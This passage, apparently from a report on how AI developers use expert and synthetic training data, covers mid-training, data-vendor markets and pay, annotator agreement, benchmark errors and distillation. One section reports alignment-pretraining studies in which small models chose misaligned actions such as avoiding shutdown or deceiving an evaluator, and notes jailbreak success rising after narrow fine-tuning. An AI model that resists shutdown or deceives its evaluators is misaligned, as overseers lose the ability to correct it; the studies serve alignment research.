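Expert data can also go into mid-training, which falls between pretraining on trillions of tokens and fine-tuning on a few thousand demonstrations. In mid-training, engineers change the mixture of data, often raise or lower the learning rate, and usually let the model read longer texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe a typical version in *Alignment Pretraining*. After pretraining on 500 billion tokens, they restarted the learning rate and extended the input from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. They then trained on another 50 billion tokens of long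 documents, better web text and multiple-choice questions. The questions made up a billion of those tokens and taught the models the format of the tests.

Expert material can make up a much larger share of this mixture than of a pretraining corpus. It also comes near the end, so less later training can overwrite it. Because the model predicts whole documents, a developer can use textbooks, case notes or records of an agent at work without turning them into questions and answers.

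Mid-training also prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing between the two stages, using the problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Using 80 percent of the computing for mid-training and 20 percent for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt scores on new problems in that range. The reverse split worked better on the hardest problems, which had 15 to 20 operations. On those, combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent. Mid-training may explain why Qwen models tend to respond better to reinforcement learning than Meta's Llama models. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama models nearly caught up after mid-training on structured reasoning.

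Some researchers want to move such data into pretraining itself. Akter and colleagues argue in *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) that early examples of reasoning give every later stage something to build on. Javanmard and colleagues cite their work to add that the benefit of good pretraining data may not show until after post-training, and that too much fine-tuning data can erase it.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek et al., 2026) examines when developers should pretrain on specialised data that they would normally save for fine-tuning. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that early exposure helps a model adapt to a field and makes what it learns harder to undo with later fine-tuning.

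NVIDIA seems to be doing something similar with Nemotron 3 Ultra. Singh points out that three categories in its pretraining mixture have "SFT" in their names, and he interprets these as conversations and questions with answers. He adds that in a mixture-of-experts model, a sudden change of material can send too many tokens to a few sub-networks, and that including this data early gives the model time to learn a stable way of dividing tokens among its sub-networks. With so much data moving between stages, Singh thinks the names of the stages matter less than whether a model is learning from supplied text or from feedback on its own attempts.

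A developer comparing different placements of expert data needs to judge the finished models, because the base models' scores can be misleading. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) showed this with the learning rate in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which improves the base model's scores. Yano and colleagues kept it constant in an 8-billion-parameter model. The base model scored 0.8 points below the best alternative, but after supervised fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points above the best alternative at that stage. The differences are small, and the experiment didn't include reinforcement learning.

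### Documents about how AI systems behave

The same question of timing applies to a model's behavior. Pretraining corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. A model might learn from this that an AI assistant is expected to behave badly.

Tice and colleagues tested the idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters. With help from Claude Opus 4.5, they wrote 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between the action developers would want and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving an evaluator. They had several models generate roughly 11 billion tokens of documents, including news stories, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces similar choices. The documents given to a model showed either only good behaviour or only bad behaviour, and made up about 1 percent of its training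 text. The team left some scenarios without documents to test whether the effect would carry over to them.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

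Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The stories often describe an AI that considers the wrong action and rejects it, and a model trained on almost no text about AI gets no examples of such reasoning.

Much of the benefit survived post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, mostly with Olmo 3's data. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model that had read stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. This may be because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has learned to represent it clearly.

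Adding the stories late in base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After post-training, models trained on the stories throughout made misaligned choices 13.2 percent of the time. The rate was 15.2 percent for models trained on them only in a short extra stage at the end of base training, which used about a tenth as much of this text. Adding the stories lowered the average score on seven general tests by 2 to 4 points, from the ordinary model's 49 percent.

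Minder and colleagues reached a different conclusion about timing. They started with a constitution, a written set of values for the assistant, and had a model add comments to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. The comments average 53 tokens and give the assistant's view of the document so far, in the first person. They trained some 3-billion-parameter models with these comments throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and others with the same comments only in mid-training.

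Early exposure made the models better at following the constitution and at handling moral dilemmas that training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated and has to choose between reporting this and hiding it so that patients can keep taking the drug. The models that saw the comments only in mid-training made no safer choices in these dilemmas than ordinary models. However, they were at least as good at refusing harmful requests from people who tried to trick them.

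Differences in the training data may explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues generated their stories from many of the test scenarios, so a short period of training on them at a late stage could directly affect how a model responded to those scenarios. The comments in the other experiment expressed general values, and a model may need to be trained on those in many contexts before it applies them to an unfamiliar dilemma.

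Values taught early still depended on later training. Early exposure helped in the dilemmas only when the fine-tuning answers expressed the same persona as the comments. When Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them became worse at following the constitution, although those with early exposure still followed it better than the others. The success rate of simple attempts to get harmful answers rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 examples from the original safety training, equal to 5 percent of the chemistry set, brought that rate back to about 2 percent and restored the lost values.

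Values that a model learns late in training may not last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on their test after training on about 3,000 documents, compared with 40 percent after training on questions and answers. The documents also contained about 27 times as many tokens that counted in training, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The advantage disappeared after further fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

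All these models are small compared with commercial ones, and most of the tests are multiple choice, so the results may not predict what an agent would do over hours of work with real tools. Tice and colleagues didn't repeat their pretraining runs because each took about 20,000 processor-hours, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Neither they nor Minder and colleagues followed up with large-scale reinforcement learning, which could weaken or strengthen values learned early. In Minder's experiments, early exposure beat late exposure on the dilemmas by about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 19 in the larger one. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and the larger model also had five times as much training text.

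### Choosing a stage

Suppose a hospital group gives a developer 20,000 answers that pharmacists wrote to patients' questions. At 110 tokens each, they total 2.2 million tokens, which would be one token in 2.7 million in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture and one in 45,000 in its mid-training mixture. Zhang and colleagues needed a share of about 1 percent for a new setting to take hold, although real text may need less. To reach 1 percent of that mid-training mixture, the pharmacists would have to write about nine million answers. Repeating the answers or having a model rewrite them in other forms would help, but a set of this size is best suited to fine-tuning. An archive of several billion tokens of textbooks and clinical guidelines would be large enough for mid-training or pretraining.

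Correcting mistakes and making updates also cost more in the earlier stages. Retraining the larger Olmo 3 base model would take weeks and cost roughly $2.3 million. Its mid-training mixture was less than 2 percent as large as its pretraining mixture, so a team could try several versions, and a small fine-tuning run costs even less. If a new guideline changes the recommended painkiller for patients on warfarin, the developer can replace a demonstration and repeat the fine-tuning within days. An explanation of how blood clots is safer to include in pretraining because it will probably be the same next year.

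Some material should influence nearly everything a model does, while other material applies to a single task. A model should admit uncertainty whether it is discussing drugs, contracts or computer code, so there is a case for spreading examples of that habit through the corpus. The format of a discharge letter matters only when someone asks for one, so a few hundred demonstrations may be enough to teach it.

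To choose a training stage for a particular task, the developer can first have the model try each of the pharmacists' questions many times. If the model answers a question well only some of the time, that question suits reinforcement learning, with a rubric to score the attempts. If it never gives a good answer, it needs a demonstration or, if it lacks the underlying knowledge, more text on the subject in mid-training.

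A model can lose what it learned in earlier stages as it trains on later data. Expert material in the final stage is least likely to be lost, but a narrow set of examples can damage other skills, as happened when instruction-following data lowered a coding score in the Olmo 3 trials. Keeping a few percent of the earlier examples in each later mixture can help the model retain what it learned earlier and adds little training. The developer should rerun the pharmacists' questions after every stage to see whether this has worked.

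## Recruiting, paying and checking domain experts

A developer that wants answers from pharmacists usually has to commission them. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit professionals as contractors, pay them by the hour and sell their work to developers. The developer can't verify every item without redoing it, so it relies on choosing good people and checking samples of their work.

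### From an order to a finished dataset

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 rubrics for patients' questions about drug safety. It first decides which drugs and countries to cover, what each rubric must contain, and how hard the questions should be. Some developers accept only questions that their current model gets wrong, which workers call "stumpers". These can take hours to find, according to Josh Dzieza's investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine (2026), based on interviews with more than 30 workers.

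The data company then screens candidates. Applicants to Mercor take an interview with an AI system, and staff review the result, as Angelo reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (2026). In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei*, Tasha Kozak, a Florida school social worker, recalls that the AI interviewer asked her for more detail about a parent in a case she had handled, much as her supervisors would.

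Automated interviews may also reward fluent speech. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that the systems count hesitations and words per minute, and treat a candidate's cadence as a sign of logical thinking. A pharmacist can speak smoothly and still miss a drug interaction, so a careful buyer would also ask for proof of a current licence and a short paid work sample.

New recruits study the guidelines and practise on items that experienced reviewers have already marked. They then start work, often in large teams. Kozak's team of 40 writes tasks based on fictional cases, another team reviews the model's responses, and a third adds further information. She thinks hundreds of people work on the project.

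For the drug-safety order, the hours might look like this. The quantities are invented.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Train 50 pharmacists on the guidelines, 4 hours each | 200 |
| Write 1,000 rubrics, 3 hours each | 3,000 |
| Have a second pharmacist check every rubric, 1 hour each | 1,000 |
| Have a senior pharmacist settle 200 disagreements, 1 hour each | 200 |
| Audit 100 finished rubrics chosen at random, 90 minutes each | 150 |
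| Total | 4,550 |

About a third of the time goes on training and checking. At $110 an hour, the pharmacists earn $500,500. The buyer pays more because the data company keeps a share. Mercor passes roughly two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) summarised. At that ratio, the buyer pays about $751,000, or $751 per rubric.

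### Measuring agreement

Having two people do the same item independently is the most direct check on quality. Suppose two pharmacists each read 100 answers from a model and decide whether each one is safe to send to a patient:

| | Second pharmacist: yes | Second pharmacist: no |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist: yes | 60 | 10 |
| First pharmacist: no | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 answers. That sounds good, but two people who said "yes" most of the time would often agree even if they never read the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

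$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. Each pharmacist says "yes" to 70 answers and "no" to 30. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say "yes" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time and both would say "no" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time, which makes p_e 0.58. Kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

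The pharmacists' agreement had a kappa of about 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The correction matters most when one verdict is rare. Suppose instead that both pharmacists say "yes" to 78 answers and "no" to only 2, with 10 disagreements each way. They still agree on 80 answers, but kappa drops to 0.05. They almost never agree on which answers are unsafe, and a buyer who looked only at the percentage of agreement would miss this.

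### Why experts disagree

Low agreement between workers can have several causes, and a buyer who assumes the wrong one will make the data worse. One cause is carelessness. A careless worker tends to disagree with everyone, fails items with known answers that the company has hidden in the queue, and may contradict their own earlier answer when shown the same item again. Retraining or replacing that person solves the problem.

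If many careful people disagree about the same criterion, its wording is probably vague. The company can reword it, have the same people mark a fresh batch, and see whether kappa rises.

Experts sometimes disagree even when the wording is clear and they have read it carefully, because professionals hold different opinions. Two pharmacists may differ on how much paracetamol a patient on warfarin can take before the clinic should be told. The professionals who graded GDPval agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. Requiring a single answer in such cases teaches the model one side's preference as if it were settled fact. The buyer can instead add details to the question until the experts agree, accept both answers, or leave the disputed point out of the score.

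Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics, but people didn't agree on what was funny. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told CNN that the project needed experts who understood how humour varies from place to place (Gold, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*).

Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, argues in a podcast from the software company Weights & Biases that agreement between annotators is a poor measure for complex tasks such as poetry and mathematics. If only one of several mathematicians notices a gap in a hard proof, a majority vote would discard the correct judgement. Kappa, a statistic that measures agreement, is more useful for simple decisions, such as whether an answer names two signs of bleeding, than for judging whole pieces of work.

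Experts who agree can still be wrong, for example when two pharmacists rely on the same outdated reference. This is one reason to have someone outside the team audit a random sample of finished items against current sources. Small audits give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If an auditor finds 8 errors in 100 items, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 15 percent.

### Errors in expert-written questions

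Qualified authors and reviewers can miss many mistakes, even in a famous test. Academics wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test, to be too hard for the models of the time. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, reported that about 29 percent of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. FutureHouse noted that reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. The test's organisers later had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate of disagreement at about 18 percent.

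Problems written by experts can contain errors even in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult problems by professional mathematicians, to address errors in 42 percent of them.

Selecting questions that models fail makes this worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and a model correctly answers 90 percent of the other 950. The buyer keeps only the questions on which the model's answer differs from the key. That leaves 95 sound questions. It also leaves all 50 faulty ones, assuming the model doesn't happen to make the same mistakes as the authors. The error rate rises from 5 percent to

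$$\frac{50}{95 + 50} \approx 34\ \text{percent}$$

Wrong answer keys become a bigger problem as models improve, because fewer sound questions survive the selection. A wrong key marks correct answers as failures in a test and rewards wrong answers in reinforcement learning. A second expert who solves each question without seeing the key can catch many of these errors, but this is expensive because the expert has to repeat the hardest part of the task. It makes sense to start with questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

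### From general annotators to specialists

The data industry began with work that needed no domain expertise. In the early 2010s, people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies. Scale AI later organised workers to draw boxes around traffic cones for self-driving cars. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, describes how chatbots shifted demand, first to rating answers and then to work that required professional expertise. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor, then a small recruitment company, for 1,200 software engineers. Mercor soon started selling directly to AI developers.

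In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 people, roughly a third of its data annotation team. Most were generalists, and the company said it would expand its team of specialist "AI tutors" tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine.

Contractors still do general work. According to Dzieza, about 5,000 people worked on a Mercor project to tag the contents of Instagram videos for Meta. Chen says that developers still buy the older types of data as well as the new ones. But Foody told CNN that by February 2026 the experts Mercor hired most were software engineers, followed by people in finance, medicine and law.

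### The size of the market

The main companies are private, so most of the figures come from their own statements, leaks or press reports.

| Company | Workers | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 30,000 active each week (company claim, reported March 2026) | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion (November 2026) |
| Surge AI | Hundreds of thousands (reported September 2026) | More than $1 billion in 2024 | About $24 billion (Forbes estimate) |
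| Scale AI | More than 700,000 graduates (company claim, reported March 2026) | About $870 million in 2024 | About $29 billion (June 2025) |
| Handshake AI | Recruits from 20 million users of its jobs site | $150 million a year at the pace of November 2025 | Not stated |

CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor's valuation doubled in about a year. Foody claims revenue of $3 billion a year, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. That figure is the company's latest monthly sales of $250 million multiplied by twelve. Such run rates grow much faster than the money received. In June 2026 the run rate was $2 billion, but revenue for the previous six months was $614 million.

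Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. Very few of them can be working regularly, because two-thirds of $250 million a month is about $167 million, which would give five million people $33 each. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each per day, or roughly nine hours of work a week at $105 an hour, the average rate that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) attributes to the company. For most contractors, this appears to be part-time work.

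Companies that recruit experts get nearly all their revenue from a few customers. Model developers accounted for about 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to the leaked document. This dependence is risky. The Australian company Appen once earned 80 percent of its revenue from five technology companies, and its market value fell from 4.3 billion dollars in 2020 to less than 130 million by late 2025.

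### What experts earn

Advertised rates vary widely. Most of the figures in this table come from Al Bayan and the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The rate for civil rights lawyers comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

| Work | Hourly pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital partners, Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | September 2026 |
| Management consultants and investment bankers, Surge AI | $300–500 | September 2026 |
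| Civil rights lawyers | $400 | October 2026 |
| Psychiatry expert, Mercor | Up to $350 | September 2026 |
| Doctors, Mercor | $110–250 | September 2026 |
| Chemists with advanced degrees, Alignerr | Up to $200 | September 2026 |
| Finance experts, Mercor | $60–180 | September 2026 |
| Lawyers, Mercor | $60–150 | September 2026 |
| Average AI trainer, according to Mercor's survey of job sites | $31 | September 2026 |
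| Video tagging for Meta, through Mercor | $21, later $16 | November 2025 |

The widely reported top rates apply to a few specialised jobs. Mercor claimed an average rate of $86 in January 2026. By September the company and its chief executive were giving figures between $105 and $125. Experts' pay may have risen, or Mercor may have hired more doctors and fewer video taggers.

Pay for AI training varies widely. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor, says his hourly pay from Mercor matches his medical pay. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours of AI training as from 40 hours of social work. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported on a company that promised Swedish-speaking annotators at least 26 euros an hour, but workers described pay as low as 3 euros.

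### Working against the clock

Many of the people Dzieza interviewed liked their first projects, then saw pay fall and deadlines tighten. Katya, a former journalist who asked to use a pseudonym, started on a well-paid project that stopped after two days and soon ended for good. Another project arrived on a Sunday evening, and the induction call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Managers posted batches of tasks at unpredictable times, and workers dropped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out.

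Workers on Meta's video project expected it to last until the end of 2025. Mercor ended it in early November and invited them to a new project with the same tasks at 24 percent less pay. Lawyers, designers and scientists also complained about inexperienced managers who gave contradictory instructions and threatened to remove slow workers.

Mercor's contractors install Insightful, a program that tracks their computer activity. The company can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. A television writer called Chris began turning it off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid whenever he exceeded the target time. Bianet describes a similar case at another, unnamed company, where a client shortened the time allowed for each task and workers received no pay for tasks that ran over.

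Data companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI. Foody said on a podcast that treating good people "incredibly well" is the most important thing in this market. Some workers found Mercor better than its rivals at first, with higher pay and human supervisors who could answer questions. Scale and Surge both face lawsuits in California over wages. Dzieza's interviewees aren't a random sample of contractors, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk, but Bianet's account closely matches theirs.

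These conditions also damage the data. One retail expert wrote tasks meant to stump AI models. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring program and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to word a task they couldn't solve. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and had it rewrite the text to sound more human. As a result, some of the expertise the buyer had paid for came from chatbots.

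Checking for agreement may not detect chatbot use, because two contractors who paste the same question into the same chatbot will probably give the same verdict, which raises kappa. Unpaid hours also distort the records. When a contractor logs three and a half hours for a six-hour task, the target looks realistic to the manager. A buyer could learn more by watching a few contractors complete tasks at full pay with no time limit, then comparing that work with the rest.

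### Spending on people and on computing

Developers publish even less about what they pay for human data than about what they pay for computing. Zhu and Kang made a rough estimate in their 2025 paper, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total 2024 revenue of the main data companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total computing cost of the final training runs for that year's major models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. By their estimate, the data cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing.

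The two totals don't cover the same things. The revenue total includes labels for self-driving cars and data for models that aren't on the list. The computing total leaves out failed runs, experiments and the construction of data centres. Including these would lower the ratio, possibly to well below 1.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, compared with 1.3 for computing. The 88 can't describe total spending, because Scale and Surge alone earned nearly $1.9 billion in 2024. Dividing that by 88 gives about $21 million for 2023, far too little for an industry that already included Scale. The figure may be an average of the companies' growth rates. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor, which started from almost nothing, accounts for most of it.

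Their calculations for single models use an assumed price of $100 per training example. The reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, an open Chinese model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing. If people had made every example, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. This comparison is hypothetical and leaves out the cost of pretraining.

Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro provides newer figures for a similar calculation. Its 30 documented steps used 1,568 prompts each, or about 47,000 in total if none repeated. At $100 each, the prompts would have cost $4.7 million to write, compared with $2.6 million for the computing in that stage. With the estimated $12.3 million for pretraining, computing comes to $14.9 million, about three times the cost of the prompts.

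Data that takes experts longer to make can cost more than computing. People in the industry told The Verge that a rubric can take 10 hours or more. At $105 an hour, a 10-hour rubric costs $1,050, so 47,000 of them would cost about $49 million, more than three times the cost of all of that computing. Xiaomi avoided most of that expense by drawing on public code and models. Whether data costs more than computing therefore depends heavily on how much of it experts make from scratch.

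Overall spending has grown since Zhu and Kang made their estimate. Investors and industry insiders put it at more than $10 billion in 2025, and an analyst at the research company PitchBook valued the industry at $17 billion or more in early 2026. Neither figure comes with a matching estimate for computing, so neither can be used to update the ratio.

### Too few experts, or too little work?

Foody told the magazine Fast Company that demand from AI developers is three to four times what Mercor can supply. Contractors describe waiting weeks for a project, competing for tasks and losing work once a model has learned what they know.

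Foody has an interest in saying that experts are scarce, since the claim appeals to recruits and investors. But Handshake's chief executive also said in 2025 that his company couldn't meet demand, and rates of several hundred dollars an hour suggest that some professionals are hard to find. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants, which is compatible with a shortage if developers want a psychiatrist this month and most applicants are writers or recent graduates. Applicants therefore can't count on getting work, even if experts are scarce.

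The video project suggests a surplus of generalists, since thousands of people moved to it despite a 24 percent pay cut. Specialist projects can also have too many workers. In the case Bianet describes, the client tripled the number of contractors while shortening the tasks. One contractor suspected that the client wanted someone always ready to take the next task. That is convenient for the client but leaves each worker with fewer hours.

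Evidence also suggests that individual jobs end when the model improves. Carolina Pérez Sands, a speech and language consultant who worked with Mercor, said that a model learned so quickly from her corrections that it relied on her less within weeks. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge, writes problems that he expects AI to be unable to solve for two years, but he has seen ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. In a passage that Longreads reprinted, Dzieza concludes that each job lasts only until machines can imitate the skill.

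Software engineers remained the group Mercor hired most even though models improved early and quickly at programming, which suggests that better models don't end demand for a whole profession. Model developers moved from short coding exercises to tasks that resemble an engineer's real work, and needed engineers to write those too. Daniel Kang, one of the two researchers behind the cost estimate, points out that total spending on human data has risen as models have improved, whereas it would have fallen if the models' general ability were replacing that data.

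Both claims can therefore be true, at different scales. A pharmacist might finish a project on common drug interactions and never see another like it, while developers look for pharmacists to write harder cases about kidney failure or pregnancy. Total demand can grow for years without giving her a steady income. Nobody publishes spending by profession over time, so we can't tell whether demand has already peaked in some fields, such as general medicine or routine contract law.

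## Using models in place of domain experts

Models can already do some version of nearly every task that developers pay experts for. Other models wrote most of the fine-tuning answers for Olmo 3, GPT-4.1 ranked many of its preference pairs, and o3-mini drafted rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues. Models also grade answers where no automatic check exists. Using models saves a great deal of money, but their judgements are useful only if they are correct.

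### Written principles in place of labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case at Anthropic of using a model in place of some human judges. Developers had usually trained assistants on tens of thousands of human judgements. Bai's team instead wrote about ten principles, covering only harmful behaviour, and had a model apply them. People still ranked answers for helpfulness and wrote many of the prompts meant to provoke bad replies.

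In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful requests. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it suggested an app. The team then used automated prompts to have the model identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. They repeated this several times with principles picked at random, then fine-tuned the model on the final versions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chose between them according to one of the principles. The team trained a reward model for reinforcement learning on these choices and people's rankings of answers for helpfulness.

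Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human judgements of harm, partly because the instructions had changed. They were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the workers whose judgements trained the earlier assistants had often rewarded evasive replies.

A pharmacist could write a principle for the warfarin question, such as "prefer the reply that is safer for a patient whose other medicines are unknown", and a model could use it to compare a million pairs of replies. But the principle contains no pharmacology, so the model has to rely on what it has already learned. If it has wrongly learned that food makes ibuprofen safe with warfarin, it will keep choosing the wrong reply, and the reward model will learn the mistake as a consistent preference.

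Anthropic has since given written principles a larger role. In January 2026, it replaced its list of separate principles with a constitution, a long document that explains the reasons behind them, because it expects a model that has learned the reasons to handle unfamiliar cases better. Its model Claude uses the constitution to write conversations and answers for training and to rank possible responses. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the draft. It also gives Claude narrower guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. These guidelines often contain knowledge that the model lacks.

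### What the same budget buys

Comparisons of human and synthetic data usually give each source the same number of examples, which leaves out the difference in price. *Human or Synthetic?* gave each source the same budget. It estimated that a human-labelled pair of answers costs $1.30, based on crowdworkers' pay in an earlier project. A synthetic pair cost 1.0 cent for general helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation. A small Llama model invented the conversations and wrote both answers, and Qwen3-32B voted 32 times on which was better. About 99 percent of the synthetic budget went on the voting.

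| Budget | Human-labelled pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | About 39,000 | About 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The team trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Another model compared their answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts for each task.

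Synthetic data gave better results than human data at budgets from $100 to $1,000. On helpfulness, human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, it didn't do so for any of the three models. Small amounts of human data made results worse. Qwen's summaries won 41 percent of comparisons before any training, 20 percent after training on 230 human-labelled pairs, and 52 percent after training on 10,000.

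For Llama and Qwen, 10,000 human-labelled pairs gave better results on helpfulness than any of the synthetic sets, including one almost ten times as large. Each human judgement was therefore worth more than a synthetic one, but it also cost about 130 times as much.

Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, probably because one small model had written all the examples and later ones added little. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent.

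Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. Even when 95 percent of a $13,000 budget was spent on human data, there were nearly seven synthetic helpfulness pairs for every human one. On summarisation, Llama won 52 to 56 percent of comparisons when trained on mixtures, 59 percent when trained on human data alone, and 72 percent when trained on synthetic data alone.

The quality of the human data varied widely. One dataset used votes on Reddit as a measure of people's preferences, and training on it made all three models less helpful. In the best dataset, annotators compared assistants' answers under written guidelines.

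None of this tests the value of domain experts, because the tasks needed no professional knowledge and the price is for crowd work. Experts would look even more expensive in such a comparison. At $110 an hour, a pharmacist who takes ten minutes to rank four replies costs about $18 per question. But noticing a wrong dose would add little to the score on a test of general helpfulness.

The trained models were also small, and a model judged the results. Two of the researchers checked its judgments on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80 percent of the time, while one agreed with the judge model 72 percent of the time and the other 76 percent. On summarisation, they agreed with each other 60 percent of the time, less often than either agreed with the judge model.

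### Distillation from specialised teachers

DeepSeek isn't the only developer that trains one model with the help of several specialised ones. Training a model to reproduce another model's outputs is called distillation, with the first model as the student and the second as the teacher. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced the version that Xiaomi also used for MiMo-V2.5. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe its three steps:

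1. Engineers fine-tune a base model on a broad set of demonstrations.
2. They make several copies and train each by reinforcement learning on one subject, such as mathematics or software. These copies become the teachers.
3. The fine-tuned model from the first step, now the student, writes its own answers to prompts from all the subjects. The teacher for that subject reads each answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.

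The difference between the two models' log-probabilities takes the place of the advantage in reinforcement learning:

$$A_t = \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student model tells a patient to take ibuprofen "with food". If the student gave the token "food" a probability of 0.2 and a medical teacher model gives it 0.05, the advantage is ln(0.05/0.2), or about −1.39, so training makes the token less likely. Training computes an advantage this way for every token the student writes.

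Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways of combining three teachers, for mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. They measured how much of the teachers' improvement over the original student each method kept:

| Method | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Average the teachers' parameters | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 78% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teachers' answers | 82% |
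| Add up the teachers' changes to the parameters | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects together | 88% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 94% |

Several of the researchers work at Xiaomi, and other teams may not find such a clear advantage. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed data did as well, and merging parameters recovered most of the gains.

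The approach has spread quickly anyway. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model that was also built by training specialists and then combining them. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using seven teachers. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* page, each of these teachers was trained on rewards specific to its subject, not through distillation alone. Those rewards depend on answer keys, tests or rubrics. If the medical teacher's rubric omitted the point about food, the teacher might give that token a probability of 0.4. The advantage would then be +0.69, and the student would become more likely to give the bad advice.

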